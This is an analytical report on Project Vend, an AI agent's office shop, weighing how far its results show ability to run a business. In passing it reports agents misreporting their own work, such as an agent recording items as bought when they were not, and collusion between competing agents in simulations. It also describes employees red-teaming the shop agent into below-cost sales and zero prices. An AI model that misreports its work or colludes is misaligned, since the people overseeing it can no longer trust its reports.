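# How far an AI-run office shop tests the ability to run a real business

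## The office shop and what ecological validity asks of it

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI agent runs a small shop inside an office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, started it in San Francisco in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company that built and supplied the shop. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads messages and records, picks an action such as a web search or a price change, receives the result and picks the next action. The shop's agent was called Claudius.

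People have since used the experiment as evidence in arguments about whether AI can run businesses. Fortune (2026) described its premise as an agent running a business "with no human input", and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the magazine that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. Anthropic was more cautious in December 2025, writing that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, although the shop had by then stopped losing money in most weeks. How far the results apply to other businesses depends first on how the shop worked.

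### The fridge, the instructions and one sale

The shop was a small refrigerator in the office lunchroom, with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month, according to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's first report on the shop, from June 2025.

The instructions gave Claudius the role of a vending machine owner whose task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The instructions also included a starting balance, a name and an email address, the locations of the machine and the storeroom, and a warning against large orders, since the machine held about 10 products per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each product. Claudius was told that it was a digital agent, and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee and answer questions for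 free. Anthropic also told it that it could sell things other than office snacks.

Claudius had tools to search the web, write emails, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack (the messaging platform that Anthropic's staff use) and change the prices at the checkout. It needed the notes because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the shop's full history would not have fit. The agent wrote down balances and projected cash flow and looked them up later.

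A typical sale began on Slack, where an employee asked for something the shop did not carry. Claudius then searched the web for suppliers. When one employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. If Claudius decided to stock an item, it set a price and wrote an email to order it. The email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Once the goods arrived, Andon Labs employees came to the office and put them in the fridge or the baskets. The customer took the item and paid at the iPad or through the payment app Venmo. Claudius monitored the stock and reordered when it ran low.

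Pre-orders were a second route. An employee suggested that Claudius take them for specialised items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. On either route, Claudius made the commercial choices (what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, how to answer a customer) and people did the lifting and carrying.

### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, described a shop with a newer model, better records and additional agents as staff.

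| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Agents | Claudius alone | Claudius, a "CEO" agent and a merchandise agent |
| Customer records | The agent's own notes | Software that tracks customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Purchase costs | Not always in view | Always visible in the inventory system |
| Web access | A search tool | A browser as well, for checking prices and delivery terms on websites |
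| Customer payments | iPad checkout, Venmo | Payment links too, so that Claudius could collect money before ordering |
| Sites | One in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York, one in London |

The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel that Anthropic had opened for the two agents. The merchandise agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Anthropic also changed the prompts so that Claudius used its research tools to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and counted this among the changes that helped most. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so every purchase went through a human. Anthropic also did not train a model for shopkeeping.

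Anthropic made these changes gradually throughout the experiment and warns that there is no clear boundary between the phases. Meanwhile, its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The newer model is therefore one of several possible reasons the second phase went better than the first, and the experiment was not designed in a way that could separate their effects.

Andon Labs was placing similar machines elsewhere. By August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had seven in the offices of AI companies and companies close to the AI industry, had used six different language models and had served more than 500 people. From here on, "office shop" means any of these machines, and "host company" means the organisation that houses a shop and whose staff are its customers.

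### Ecological validity and its two neighbours

Ecological validity is how well the conditions of a test match those to which people apply its conclusions. Schmuckler's encyclopedia entry *Ecological Validity* (2026) defines it similarly, as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the 1940s, meant something narrower. He was interested in how a creature uses sensory cues to judge its surroundings. Suppose a researcher records the size of an object's image on the retina and the object's actual distance across many everyday scenes. The correlation between the two is the ecological validity of image size as a cue to distance. This correlation is a property of the cue and the environment, and its definition doesn't require an experiment.

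Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for the demand that experiments resemble the conditions to which their results are meant to apply. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains it as ordinary sampling theory. Psychologists tested many subjects so that they could generalise to people, but they tested them in only one or two situations and generalised to other situations anyway. In studies of how accurately people judge the character of others, hundreds of participants might all judge the same person. Hammond's rule is that results extend only to the circumstances the researcher has sampled. By that rule, the results from the office shops extend only to the offices of technology companies, because Andon Labs had varied the model six ways and counted hundreds of customers but had sampled no other kind of setting.

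Hammond regarded the modern use of "ecological validity" as a corruption, but Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment itself. A shopkeeper relies on cues such as requests, complaints and a run on one product. In an office shop, the main cue is a Slack message from an employee. If these messages are better or worse predictors of paying demand than the cues available to a street shop, the agent has practised on a different problem, even though the fridge and the money are real.

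The broad modern sense does invite loose talk. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that researchers call experiments ecologically invalid without saying which environment they have in mind, and retell a quarrel from the end of the nineteenth century to make the point. Edward Thorndike had put hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had pointed to no concrete unfitness in the boxes and had simply named them unnatural. I̶n̶

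 the same way, "it is only an office fridge" is no argument until someone names the features of the office that matter and the kind of business in question.

AI researchers have adopted the term, and they also use it vaguely. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions from company data, counts a task as ecologically valid if its data and questions are representative of the real world. Domain experts check that the tasks resemble those of real companies, but they do not have to check whether the underlying distributions are realistic.

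Schmuckler proposes judging separately how well a test's setting, stimuli and available responses match those of its target. The first office shop was set in a lunchroom, its stimuli were mostly messages from colleagues of the people running the experiment, and the AI could not send real email or pay suppliers directly. A test can match its target well on one dimension and badly on another, so a single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" would leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

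External validity differs from ecological validity, though some authors treat them as the same. It concerns whether a result holds with other customers, in other places or with another model. Assessing ecological validity only requires comparing the test's conditions with those of the target setting, whereas the direct way to check external validity is to repeat the test elsewhere and see whether the result recurs. The New York and London sites help test external validity, since a result that recurs in three cities is not peculiar to one lunchroom. They do little for ecological validity if the target is a street shop, because they are offices too.

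*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) frames construct validity as the question "Are we measuring what we claim to measure?" The question arises whenever a test stands in for an attribute that nobody can measure directly, such as skill at business. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out the steps between the attribute and the score: a loose background concept, a precise version of it, an instrument, and the measurements it yields. For Project Vend, the loose concept is the ability to run a business, the instrument is the shop, and the main measurement is the shop's balance over time. People most easily skip the second step, making the concept precise.

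### Business autonomy

In this report, the ability to run a real business means business autonomy, meaning running a business for weeks or months, including recovering from mistakes, without people making or correcting the decisions. This definition follows Anthropic's stated reason for choosing a shop, which was that the economic usefulness of models depends on their working for days or weeks without human intervention.

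Under this definition, physical help does not count against an agent. An owner who pays a delivery firm still runs the business, and Claudius could pay Andon Labs to stack shelves. If a person cancels a bad order, that does count, because the person has corrected the agent's decision. Some help falls in between, such as reminding an agent of its profit goal, which influences its decisions without overruling them. Andon Labs found that such reminders helped keep an agent on track, and that both its own employees and well-meaning customers gave them.

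Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, treat the shop as an open-world evaluation, their term for a long, messy task in a real setting that researchers study closely over a small number of runs. They think such evaluations have better construct validity than standard benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can grade. Their method also allows people to step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a website's check for human visitors. This makes sense if the aim is to learn the most an agent can do under favourable conditions, but a claim of business autonomy is about ordinary conditions in which nobody steps in. Kapoor and colleagues warn that without careful records of interventions, headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy, and that a single success may be weak evidence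 of how a typical attempt would go.

### How the shop differs from an independent business

The comparison needs a definite target. An independent business, for this purpose, pays for its premises, wins its customers from other sellers, deals with the authorities and bears its own losses. The office shop differs from it in these ways:

- Volume. The first shop was one fridge with baskets on top. Andon Labs' seven machines had together sold a little over $14,000 of goods by late August 2025.
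- Captive customers. The buyers were there because they worked there. The shop did not have to draw them in from anywhere else.
- Free space. The shop stood in the host company's lunchroom. The published instructions set a fee for labour but mention no rent.
- No rival sellers. No other shop competed for the same lunchroom, although a staff fridge next to it offered some of the same drinks free.
- Little contact with tax or regulation. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes the agent filing a tax return, applying for a permit or preparing for an inspection.
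- A forgiving host. Anthropic was landlord, experimenter and developer of the model at once. After a first phase that lost money, it supplied better tools and opened more sites.
- Absorbed losses. The instructions threatened bankruptcy below $0, but no independent owner had savings in the shop, and its losses fell on the organisations behind the experiment.

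## When a result from an easier setting carries over

Most of these differences make a shopkeeper's life easier. If all of them did, an agent's failure in the office shop would carry over to the market, because an agent that can't make money with free space, captive customers and no rivals won't make money once it has to pay rent and compete. Its success wouldn't carry over, since the free space may be the only reason it succeeded. If a test is harder than the market in every way, success carries over but failure doesn't. When a test is easier in some ways and harder in others, neither carries over automatically.

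The rule applies to the agent's chance of making a profit, not to the result of a single run. If the office is easier in every respect, the agent's chance in the market can't be higher than its chance in the office. Evidence of a low chance in the office is therefore evidence of a low chance in the market, but if the office chance is high, the market chance could still be anywhere from zero up to that level. One losing month is only modest evidence that the office chance is low, because an agent with a 70% chance of success still loses money three times in ten. Claudius's first month is stronger evidence than a single loss would be, because Claudius repeated its mistakes. Anthropic reported that it announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days.

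### Which differences help the agent and which hurt it

The table compares the office shop with an independent business.

| Difference in the office | Effect on the agent's task | Skill it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low volume | Easier: few orders to track at once | Handling many requests in parallel |
| Captive customers | Easier: the buyers are already in the building | Choosing a location, attracting people to it |
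| Free space | Easier | Earning enough to cover rent |
| No rival sellers | Easier | Pricing against a competitor who reacts |
| Free drinks next to the till | Harder for those drinks | None: the agent has to notice the problem |
| Colleagues who set out to trick it | Harder | Serving a public that mostly just wants to buy |
| Requests arrive on Slack | Different | Reading demand from sales and from people who leave without buying |
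| Andon Labs plays the wholesaler (first phase) | Different: a cooperative supplier, but a partly false picture of the world | Finding and holding on to real suppliers |
| A person makes every purchase | Easier: someone can catch a bad order | Controlling its own spending |
| Little contact with tax or regulation | Easier | Knowing the law, meeting deadlines |
| Forgiving host | Easier | Diagnosing its own weaknesses and paying for the remedy |
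| Absorbed losses | Easier | Rationing cash when one mistake can close the shop |

These judgements are about a language model, and some would differ for a person. A model may well handle tax forms more easily than a human shopkeeper but have more trouble spotting a prankster.

The free drinks were a mild handicap. An ordinary shop has no competitor giving away Coke Zero every day, but Claudius could have stocked something else. The employees' tricks matter more. Anthropic wrote that employees immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave, and later described this as red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid, and the craze for cubes began with an employee's light-hearted request. Mischief therefore plausibly contributed to the loss that people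 cite as the shop's failure.

Captive customers may be the most valuable of the features that help the agent in an office shop. Andon Market, the San Francisco store that an agent called Luna has run since April 2026, is in a good spot for foot traffic. Yet an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found nobody else inside on a sunny weekday afternoon.

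The office shop differs from the market in ways that push the result in both directions, so the first phase's overall loss doesn't carry over directly, but individual mistakes can. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Claudius didn't need to resist manipulation to accept the offer, and the free fridge didn't affect the decision. The agent would have no better chance of spotting an $85 margin in a street shop, so this failure does carry over for that model.

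### What would license a transfer

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a list of differences between two settings a list of threats, meaning explanations of what may go wrong when a result from one is applied to the other. They complain that researchers seldom state the assumptions that, if true, would justify applying the result. Citing threats is safer, because stating an assumption explicitly invites criticism.

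Under the theory of transportability, a causal effect found in one setting can be applied to another if the factors that differ between them don't affect the outcome, or if researchers can measure those factors and adjust for them. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, describes the problem as deciding whether "commonalities override differences".

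The simplest case in *External Validity* is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, a researcher can keep the results for each age group and weight them by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The notation do(x) means that the researcher sets the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. The star marks New York. The trial supplies the first term on the right, and ordinary population data supply the second.

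The same calculation works for a shop. In an example with invented figures, an agent that answers customers' price requests sells at a loss in 50% of its dealings with testers, who want to trick it, and 5% of its dealings with ordinary buyers. In the office, 60% of requests come from testers, so the overall loss rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. In a street shop where testers make only 5% of requests, it is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 7%. The office rate is more than four times the street shop's because the mix of customers differs, although the agent is no better at handling either group.

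This adjustment goes wrong if the researcher measures a stand-in for the factor that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill, which correlates with age but does not affect how people respond. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker will tend to be younger than an equally skilled Angeleno, and so to respond differently. In the shop, a researcher might use "customer who asks for a discount" as a stand-in for "tester". Suppose nine in ten such customers are testers in the office, but only one in ten on the street. The loss rate among them is then 45.5% in the office and 9.5% on the street, so applying the office figure to the street would overstate the problem almost fivefold.

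The treatment can also change the factor. Taking a drug doesn't change someone's age, but people may play tricks on a shopkeeper because it is an AI. If they do, the weights must describe the customers of an AI-run street shop, and even a very large survey of ordinary shops can't supply them.

The sum needs an office result for every condition found in the market, but the office never had some of those conditions. For example, there is no figure from the office for how Claudius sets prices when a rival undercuts it. The office had ordinary buyers as well as testers, so researchers could in principle use the full sales records to correct for the tricks, but not for the missing rivals. Rent is easier to correct for because an accountant can subtract it from the profit, as long as having to pay it would not have changed what the agent did.

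Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, nothing learned in one place carries over to the other. Most variables would need a marker for the shop's total profit, but few would for a narrow finding, such as how often the agent checks a supplier's price before quoting its own. Neither of Anthropic's reports breaks losses down by type of customer, so outsiders cannot do even the simple sum with real figures.

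### The gap between the task and the ability

A result can also mislead even in its original setting if the test has poor construct validity, meaning that its task is a weak guide to the ability the test is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for this weakness.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the articles compared their test with a more realistic setting. Project Vend compares well with them, because stocking a fridge for paying customers is a complete task. But it is also a convenience sample, since Anthropic used the lunchroom it had. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam for people without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's marks on it do not predict how the model will do with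 larger numbers. Project Vend similarly tests a model on the problems that arise in a lunchroom, so its results may not predict how the model would handle the problems of another business.

They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. Running a business is a composite ability, and a shop's balance combines sourcing, pricing, bookkeeping and resistance to fraud into one number. Anthropic's December 2025 account is more useful where it separates them. Claudius had become reliable at finding goods, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales with customers who dealt in good faith, but staff who didn't could still easily deceive it.

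They also warn that a model may fail a test because it lacks a secondary skill, such as producing answers in a rigid format, even though it has the ability being tested. In the first phase, Claudius couldn't always see what it had paid for its stock, so selling below cost may have been partly a bookkeeping problem that better software could fix without any change in the model's judgement.

### How Anthropic read failure and success

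Early in its June 2025 report, Anthropic made an argument of this kind. It reasoned that because the business was fairly straightforward, failure would suggest that "vibe management" would not yet become the new "vibe coding", the practice of having a model write software from loose instructions with little checking. Success would suggest ways for existing businesses to grow faster, or new business models. Claudius lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius for the office vending market. Yet the company also concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", though it acknowledged that this might seem counterintuitive.

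Anthropic would have counted a profit at the shop as evidence in favour of AI managers, but it hardly counted the shop's failure as evidence against them. It gave the failure less weight because most of the mistakes looked fixable. An equally careful reader would also have given a profit less weight, because the shop had free space and captive customers, but Anthropic's statement about success made no such allowance.

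Anthropic has a fairly good reply. It proposed firmer prompts, better search, customer-tracking software and, in the longer term, training that rewards sound business decisions. It also expected general progress in models to help, particularly with long histories. It added that an AI manager need not be perfect to be used, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. The two conclusions also concern different times and roles. "Not yet" is about the present, while "on the horizon" is a prediction about middle managers, who have superiors to correct them, unlike independent owners.

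The reply also included a testable prediction that better tools and newer models would improve the shop. In the second phase they largely did, but some remedies worked much less well than others. After Anthropic added the CEO agent, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so much of the generosity continued in other forms. Anthropic offered no remedy for the episode in spring 2025 when Claudius mistook itself for a human, because the company did not understand what had triggered it.

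So the reading of the result was one-sided, though the forecast was reasonable. The forecast rested mostly on a view about how fast models and their tools improve, and the shop's first month added little to that view beyond a list of faults to fix. Who fixes them also matters. An owner who buys an agent with last year's faults already fixed can fairly call it autonomous. But if the supplier's engineers must keep finding and fixing new ones while the business runs, they are doing part of the manager's job.

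By December 2025 Anthropic was claiming somewhat more. It wrote that agents were "on the cusp" of roles such as running a business by themselves but were not there yet, and that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. "On the cusp" is an inference from success, the kind of inference that the office's easy features weaken most. Anthropic partly corrected for this by noting the help its agents still needed. But "completely robust" is a stricter standard than human shopkeepers meet, since they get cheated too.

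### Petersson's zero, two and five years

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson estimated that AI was zero years from running a vending machine company, perhaps two from running something like Walmart and perhaps five from health care, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. On this account, the businesses differ in regulatory complexity and physical unpredictability, not in the intelligence they require.

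The zero has the most evidence, but how far that evidence supports it depends on what "a vending machine company" means. The phrase could mean a fridge in a host company's lunchroom, or an independent operator that has to persuade site owners to accept its machines and pay for the ones that fail. The office shops support only the narrower reading. Supporting Petersson's remark that humans could hardly do better would also require a comparison with a similar fridge under a human manager, which neither of Anthropic's reports describes.

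The two and the five are extrapolations from a single point. Petersson expects regulation and physical unpredictability to cause delay, but the office doesn't test either of them much, or volume. Before the conference where he spoke, about 25 Fortune journalists gave an Andon Labs agent the job of buying items for the attendees. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. A large retailer has far more than a hundred parallel tasks, and Petersson conceded that agents get "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred and do better in simpler operations.

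Petersson suggested that big companies test an AI themselves by letting it run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one. This would expose bad decisions cheaply, but it would give no evidence about how the agent copes with the consequences, because customers and suppliers never react to decisions made only in the copy. Petersson also has a commercial interest in whether agents can run companies. In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform on which outsiders can have agents run their companies, according to the French news report *Andon Labs lance Pion*.

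### Old failures and newer models

The rule for carrying a result over to another setting assumes the same agent in both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first shop in spring 2025, so citing its failure against an agent of late 2026 changes the agent as well as the setting. That failure is not evidence about current models, which would have to be tested themselves.

If newer models are at least as good at a task as older ones, an old success in the office shop still shows that they can do it there, but an old failure no longer shows that they can't. Moving to a harsher market has the opposite effect, since a failure in the office still counts against the model but a success no longer shows that it can do the task. The 2025 results therefore settle very little about whether an AI could run a street shop in late 2026, when both the model and the setting would be different, but researchers can use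 them to decide which mistakes to look for.

Separating the two effects requires holding one of them constant. Andon Labs did this with a decision from its public store. After Luna recommended dismissing an employee, the company replayed the scenario on seven frontier models, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Because the situation is the same, any differences between the seven answers come from the models or from chance.

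Comparing the office machine with the public store and café is rougher, but it suggests that the setting explains the difference in results. *Andon Labs lance Pion* recounts that frontier models could run the office machine profitably by late 2025, but the store and café lost money at first because of rent and wages. The San Francisco store's $100,000 had shrunk to just over $60,000 after about five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). An outdated model is an unlikely explanation, because the store opened later and had access to newer models. The comparison still shows more about money than about skill, since even a perfectly competent agent would earn less after paying rent.

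Some weaknesses seen in older models have persisted in newer ones. Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made Claudius too soft on its customers. In July 2026, when Luna was running on the much newer Claude Fable 5, it logged "no issue" after an employee opened the store 91 minutes late, News Anyway reported. Luna had also forgotten its own attendance policy, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. These lapses are evidence about recent agents, although Luna was dealing with staff rather than customers and the resemblance to Claudius in 2025 may be partly superficial. Andon Labs also distinguishes mistakes that disappear in smarter models from behavior that gets worse in them, such as the collusion between competing agents that it began to see in its simulations with Claude Opus 4.6.

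## What the shop's profit figures include and leave out

Anthropic has published the shop's financial results as two charts and a few other figures. The chart for spring 2025 shows Claudius's net value, meaning what the business was worth at a given moment. The chart for the later phase shows weekly profit. Anthropic does not define either measure and has released no accounts that would let an outsider check what went into them.

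### A loss of about $230

Sherry's *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* reports that Claudius's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770 between 13 March and 17 April 2025. Anthropic blamed the steepest drop on the bulk purchase of metal cubes. Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* describes an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes that cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day in April.

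The two accounts probably describe the same drop, though one attributes it to buying the cubes and the other to selling them. When the loss appears depends on how net value counts unsold stock. If stock counts at cost, buying cubes only exchanges cash for goods of equal recorded value, and the loss appears when the shop sells them. If stock counts at its expected selling price, the loss appears at purchase. If stock doesn't count at all, every purchase looks like a loss at first, and the closing $770 leaves out whatever was still in the fridge.

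On any of these readings, very few decisions produced the result. If Claudius was worth about $900 on the morning of the fire sale, its 17% loss on the cubes was roughly $150, or two-thirds of the whole loss. The $100 six-pack sale that Claudius passed up would have brought in about $85 before delivery costs. Without the cube loss and with that sale, the shop would have ended its first phase about where it began. Claudius also made plenty of smaller mistakes, so the loss wasn't just bad luck, but its size is a poor measure of how bad the agent was.

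### Profitable weeks from October

In December 2025 Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had been "largely eliminated". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the chart behind that claim as showing heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 and only profitable weeks from October on.

The chart adds all locations together. Anthropic went from one machine to four during the period, so the weekly total could rise just because there were more machines, and a good week in one office could offset a bad one in another.

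One machine seems to be missing from the total. In mid-November, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern reported, in an article reprinted by To Vima, that journalists talked the agent into dropping every price to zero and that it was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom got some of this back by returning a PlayStation 5. Those weeks fall within the unbroken run of profits. The other sites may have earned enough to cover the newsroom's losses, but it is more likely that the chart leaves the newsroom out, since Anthropic lists the shop's locations as San Francisco, New York and London.

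The only dollar figures for the second phase come from messages written by Seymour Cash, the CEO agent. In one, it congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75 in a day, 208% of target, which implies a daily target of about $197. It also put third-quarter revenue at $2,649.20 so far, against a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 still to go. The remaining amount should be $12,350.80. The $63.55 difference is small, and the agent may have combined balances from different moments. In another message, it announced that the business had gone from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline" overnight. A language model wrote all these figures, and Anthropic doesn't confirm them.

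Even if the figures are roughly right, they measure revenue, and nobody outside the experiment knows how much of it was profit. According to the message, the shop had so far reached only 17.7% of its quarterly target.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, partly to stop Claudius from giving money away. After it arrived, discounts fell by 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour Cash turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic pointed out that these give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

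These percentages can't settle whether the CEO agent helped, because Anthropic doesn't give the amounts they started from. Let D, G, R and C stand for the weekly cost of discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before the change, and assume that the average value of each stayed the same. The CEO agent then saved money only if

0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C

With invented starting values of $100 a week for discounts and $20 for each of the other three, the saving is $90 and the extra cost is $60, so the shop gains $30 a week. If refunds had started at $50 instead, the extra cost would be $120 and the shop would lose $30 a week. Anthropic thought a net loss from these changes was quite possible, writing that the business may have started making money in spite of the CEO agent.

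Some of the refunds may have been proper. A shop that takes payment before ordering, as Claudius could by then, has to return the money when an order falls through. Anthropic doesn't separate these refunds from those given just because customers asked. It attributed the CEO agent's leniency to the fact that the agent ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

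### Costs that somebody else paid

Full-cost profit is revenue minus every cost that an independent owner would bear, including subsidies, meaning any business costs that someone else pays. The table compares the usual costs of a small shop with what Anthropic and Andon Labs have disclosed.

| Cost | In the office shop | For an independent owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock | Deducted, since Anthropic shows a margin for each product | The same |
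| Spoilage and theft | Unknown | A few percent of sales |
| Restocking labour | An hourly fee in the instructions, but no word on whether profit deducts it | Wages, travel, payroll taxes |
| Space | Free | Rent, or a share of sales |
| Power | No charge mentioned | An electricity bill, or part of the rent |
| Equipment | Andon Labs built the hardware and bought a laser etcher | Purchase, repairs, depreciation |
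| AI use | Unknown | A monthly bill from the model's developer |
| Payment fees | Unknown | A percentage of most sales |
| Tax and insurance | No mention | Sales tax, income tax, premiums |
| Engineers' time | Anthropic and Andon Labs | A software subscription or a developer |

Labour is the largest uncertainty. The instructions for the first shop told Claudius that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work, but the published version has a placeholder instead of the rate, and neither of Anthropic's reports mentions such a payment. At $25 an hour, about nine hours of labour would cost as much as the shop's entire $230 loss. That is less than two hours a week over the five weeks. If Claudius was paying a similar fee, labour could explain much of the loss. If it wasn't, the loss would have been considerably larger with labour included.

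At the later sites, the hosts did part of the work. Anthropic thanked two people for keeping the shop stocked in their offices. In the newsroom, Stern, who was paid as a journalist, received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and logged the goods.

Anthropic provided the space for free because it liked the idea. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Petersson recalled that Andon Labs wanted a real machine but expected vandalism in a public place, so it pitched the project to Anthropic, which offered room. Anthropic was therefore also providing security. Andon Labs' vending simulation charged the business a daily fee for its location, $2 in one well-known run, so it was stricter than the real shop in this respect.

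A product's margin looks higher if it leaves out the cost of equipment. Tungsten cubes lost money in the first phase. Clothius, the merchandise agent, later made a profit on some of them, and Anthropic wrote that this became much easier once Andon Labs had bought a laser etcher to engrave logos in-house. If the margin on a cube counts the metal but not the etcher, some of that profit is a return on Andon Labs' investment. As a hypothetical example, an etcher that costs $3,000 and saves $30 per cube would have to engrave 100 cubes to recover its cost.

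The cost of AI use is harder to estimate. The second phase had three agents working, and someone had to pay for their conversations, including those in which two of them sometimes chatted through the night about eternal transcendence. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, said rerunning the leading models through the company's simulation is "really expensive", but that involves repeating a simulated year for every model, and running a single fridge should take far less AI use.

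Payment fees and tax would reduce profit by smaller amounts. Cashless payments made up 71% of vending sales in 2024, according to Vertical IQ's *Vending Machine Operators*, and the share is probably close to 100% in an office shop with an iPad checkout. Sales tax varies between states. The *2025 Annual Report* of NAMA, the American vending trade association, describes its support for bills in Virginia and West Virginia to tax vending in the same way as grocery shops.

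Some of the engineers' time went into building tools that any number of shops can share, so it would be unfair to charge one shop the whole cost of Claudius's software. But the time people spend looking after a particular shop does belong in that shop's costs. A human checked each of Claudius's purchases, for example, and every shop would need that work for as long as the check is required.

### What $2,649 of sales would pay for

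The CEO agent's revenue figure allows a rough calculation under two assumptions. The first is a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of each sale is left after paying for the goods. Seymour Cash had forbidden any price below that margin, but nobody has published the shop's actual margin. The second is a labour cost of $25 an hour. Vertical IQ put wages at convenience retailers and vending operators at $18.62 an hour in July 2026, and the rest allows for payroll taxes and travel.

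Sales of $2,649 would then leave about $1,325, which 53 hours of work would use up, so each hour of labour needs $50 of sales. Those 53 hours have to cover checks on orders, deliveries, stocking, cleaning and complaints. The message gives no date, so the sales could have taken four weeks, which allows about 13 hours of work a week, or eight weeks, which allows fewer than seven.

An independent owner would have other costs. The next table adds three of them: a host fee of 25% of sales, losses of 4% and payment fees of 3%. The first two rates come from sources discussed below, and the third is a guess.

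| Item | Assumed share of sales | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | | $2,649 |
| Stock | 50% | −$1,325 |
| Fee to the host | 25% | −$662 |
| Theft and other losses | 4% | −$106 |
| Payment fees | 3% | −$79 |
| Left for labour, AI use, equipment, insurance and engineers | 18% | $477 |

The remaining $477 would cover 19 hours of labour, leaving nothing to pay for the AI. A shop can therefore show a healthy margin on every item and a profit every week, yet lose money once all its costs are counted. Only Anthropic and Andon Labs have the figures needed to tell whether this was true of the office shop.

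### How commercial operators make their money

Vending companies make the same calculations on a larger scale. The trade publication VendingMarketWatch estimated American vending and micro-market sales at $33.85 billion in 2024. A micro market is an unattended self-checkout shop, often in a workplace, and the office shop is more like one than like a locked vending machine. Micro-market operators reported losing an average of 4% of their goods to theft and similar causes.

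VendingMarketWatch's *Income Statement Provides Road Map to Higher Profits* (2007) gives an example in which a typical operator spends about 50 cents of every dollar of sales on goods. Payroll and other operating costs took 49.6% of sales at the typical firm in NAMA's survey for that year and 43.7% at the most profitable firms. Its author, finance officer Paul Humphrey, put the industry's final profit at 2% to 3% of sales.

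His more surprising finding is that the most profitable firms had lower gross profit, by 2.4 percentage points, but more than made up for it by spending almost 6 points less on payroll and overheads. The best commercial vending operators therefore stood out for how they managed labour, vehicles, warehouses and routes, rather than for the margin on their goods. The office shop mostly either didn't have these costs or didn't visibly pay them.

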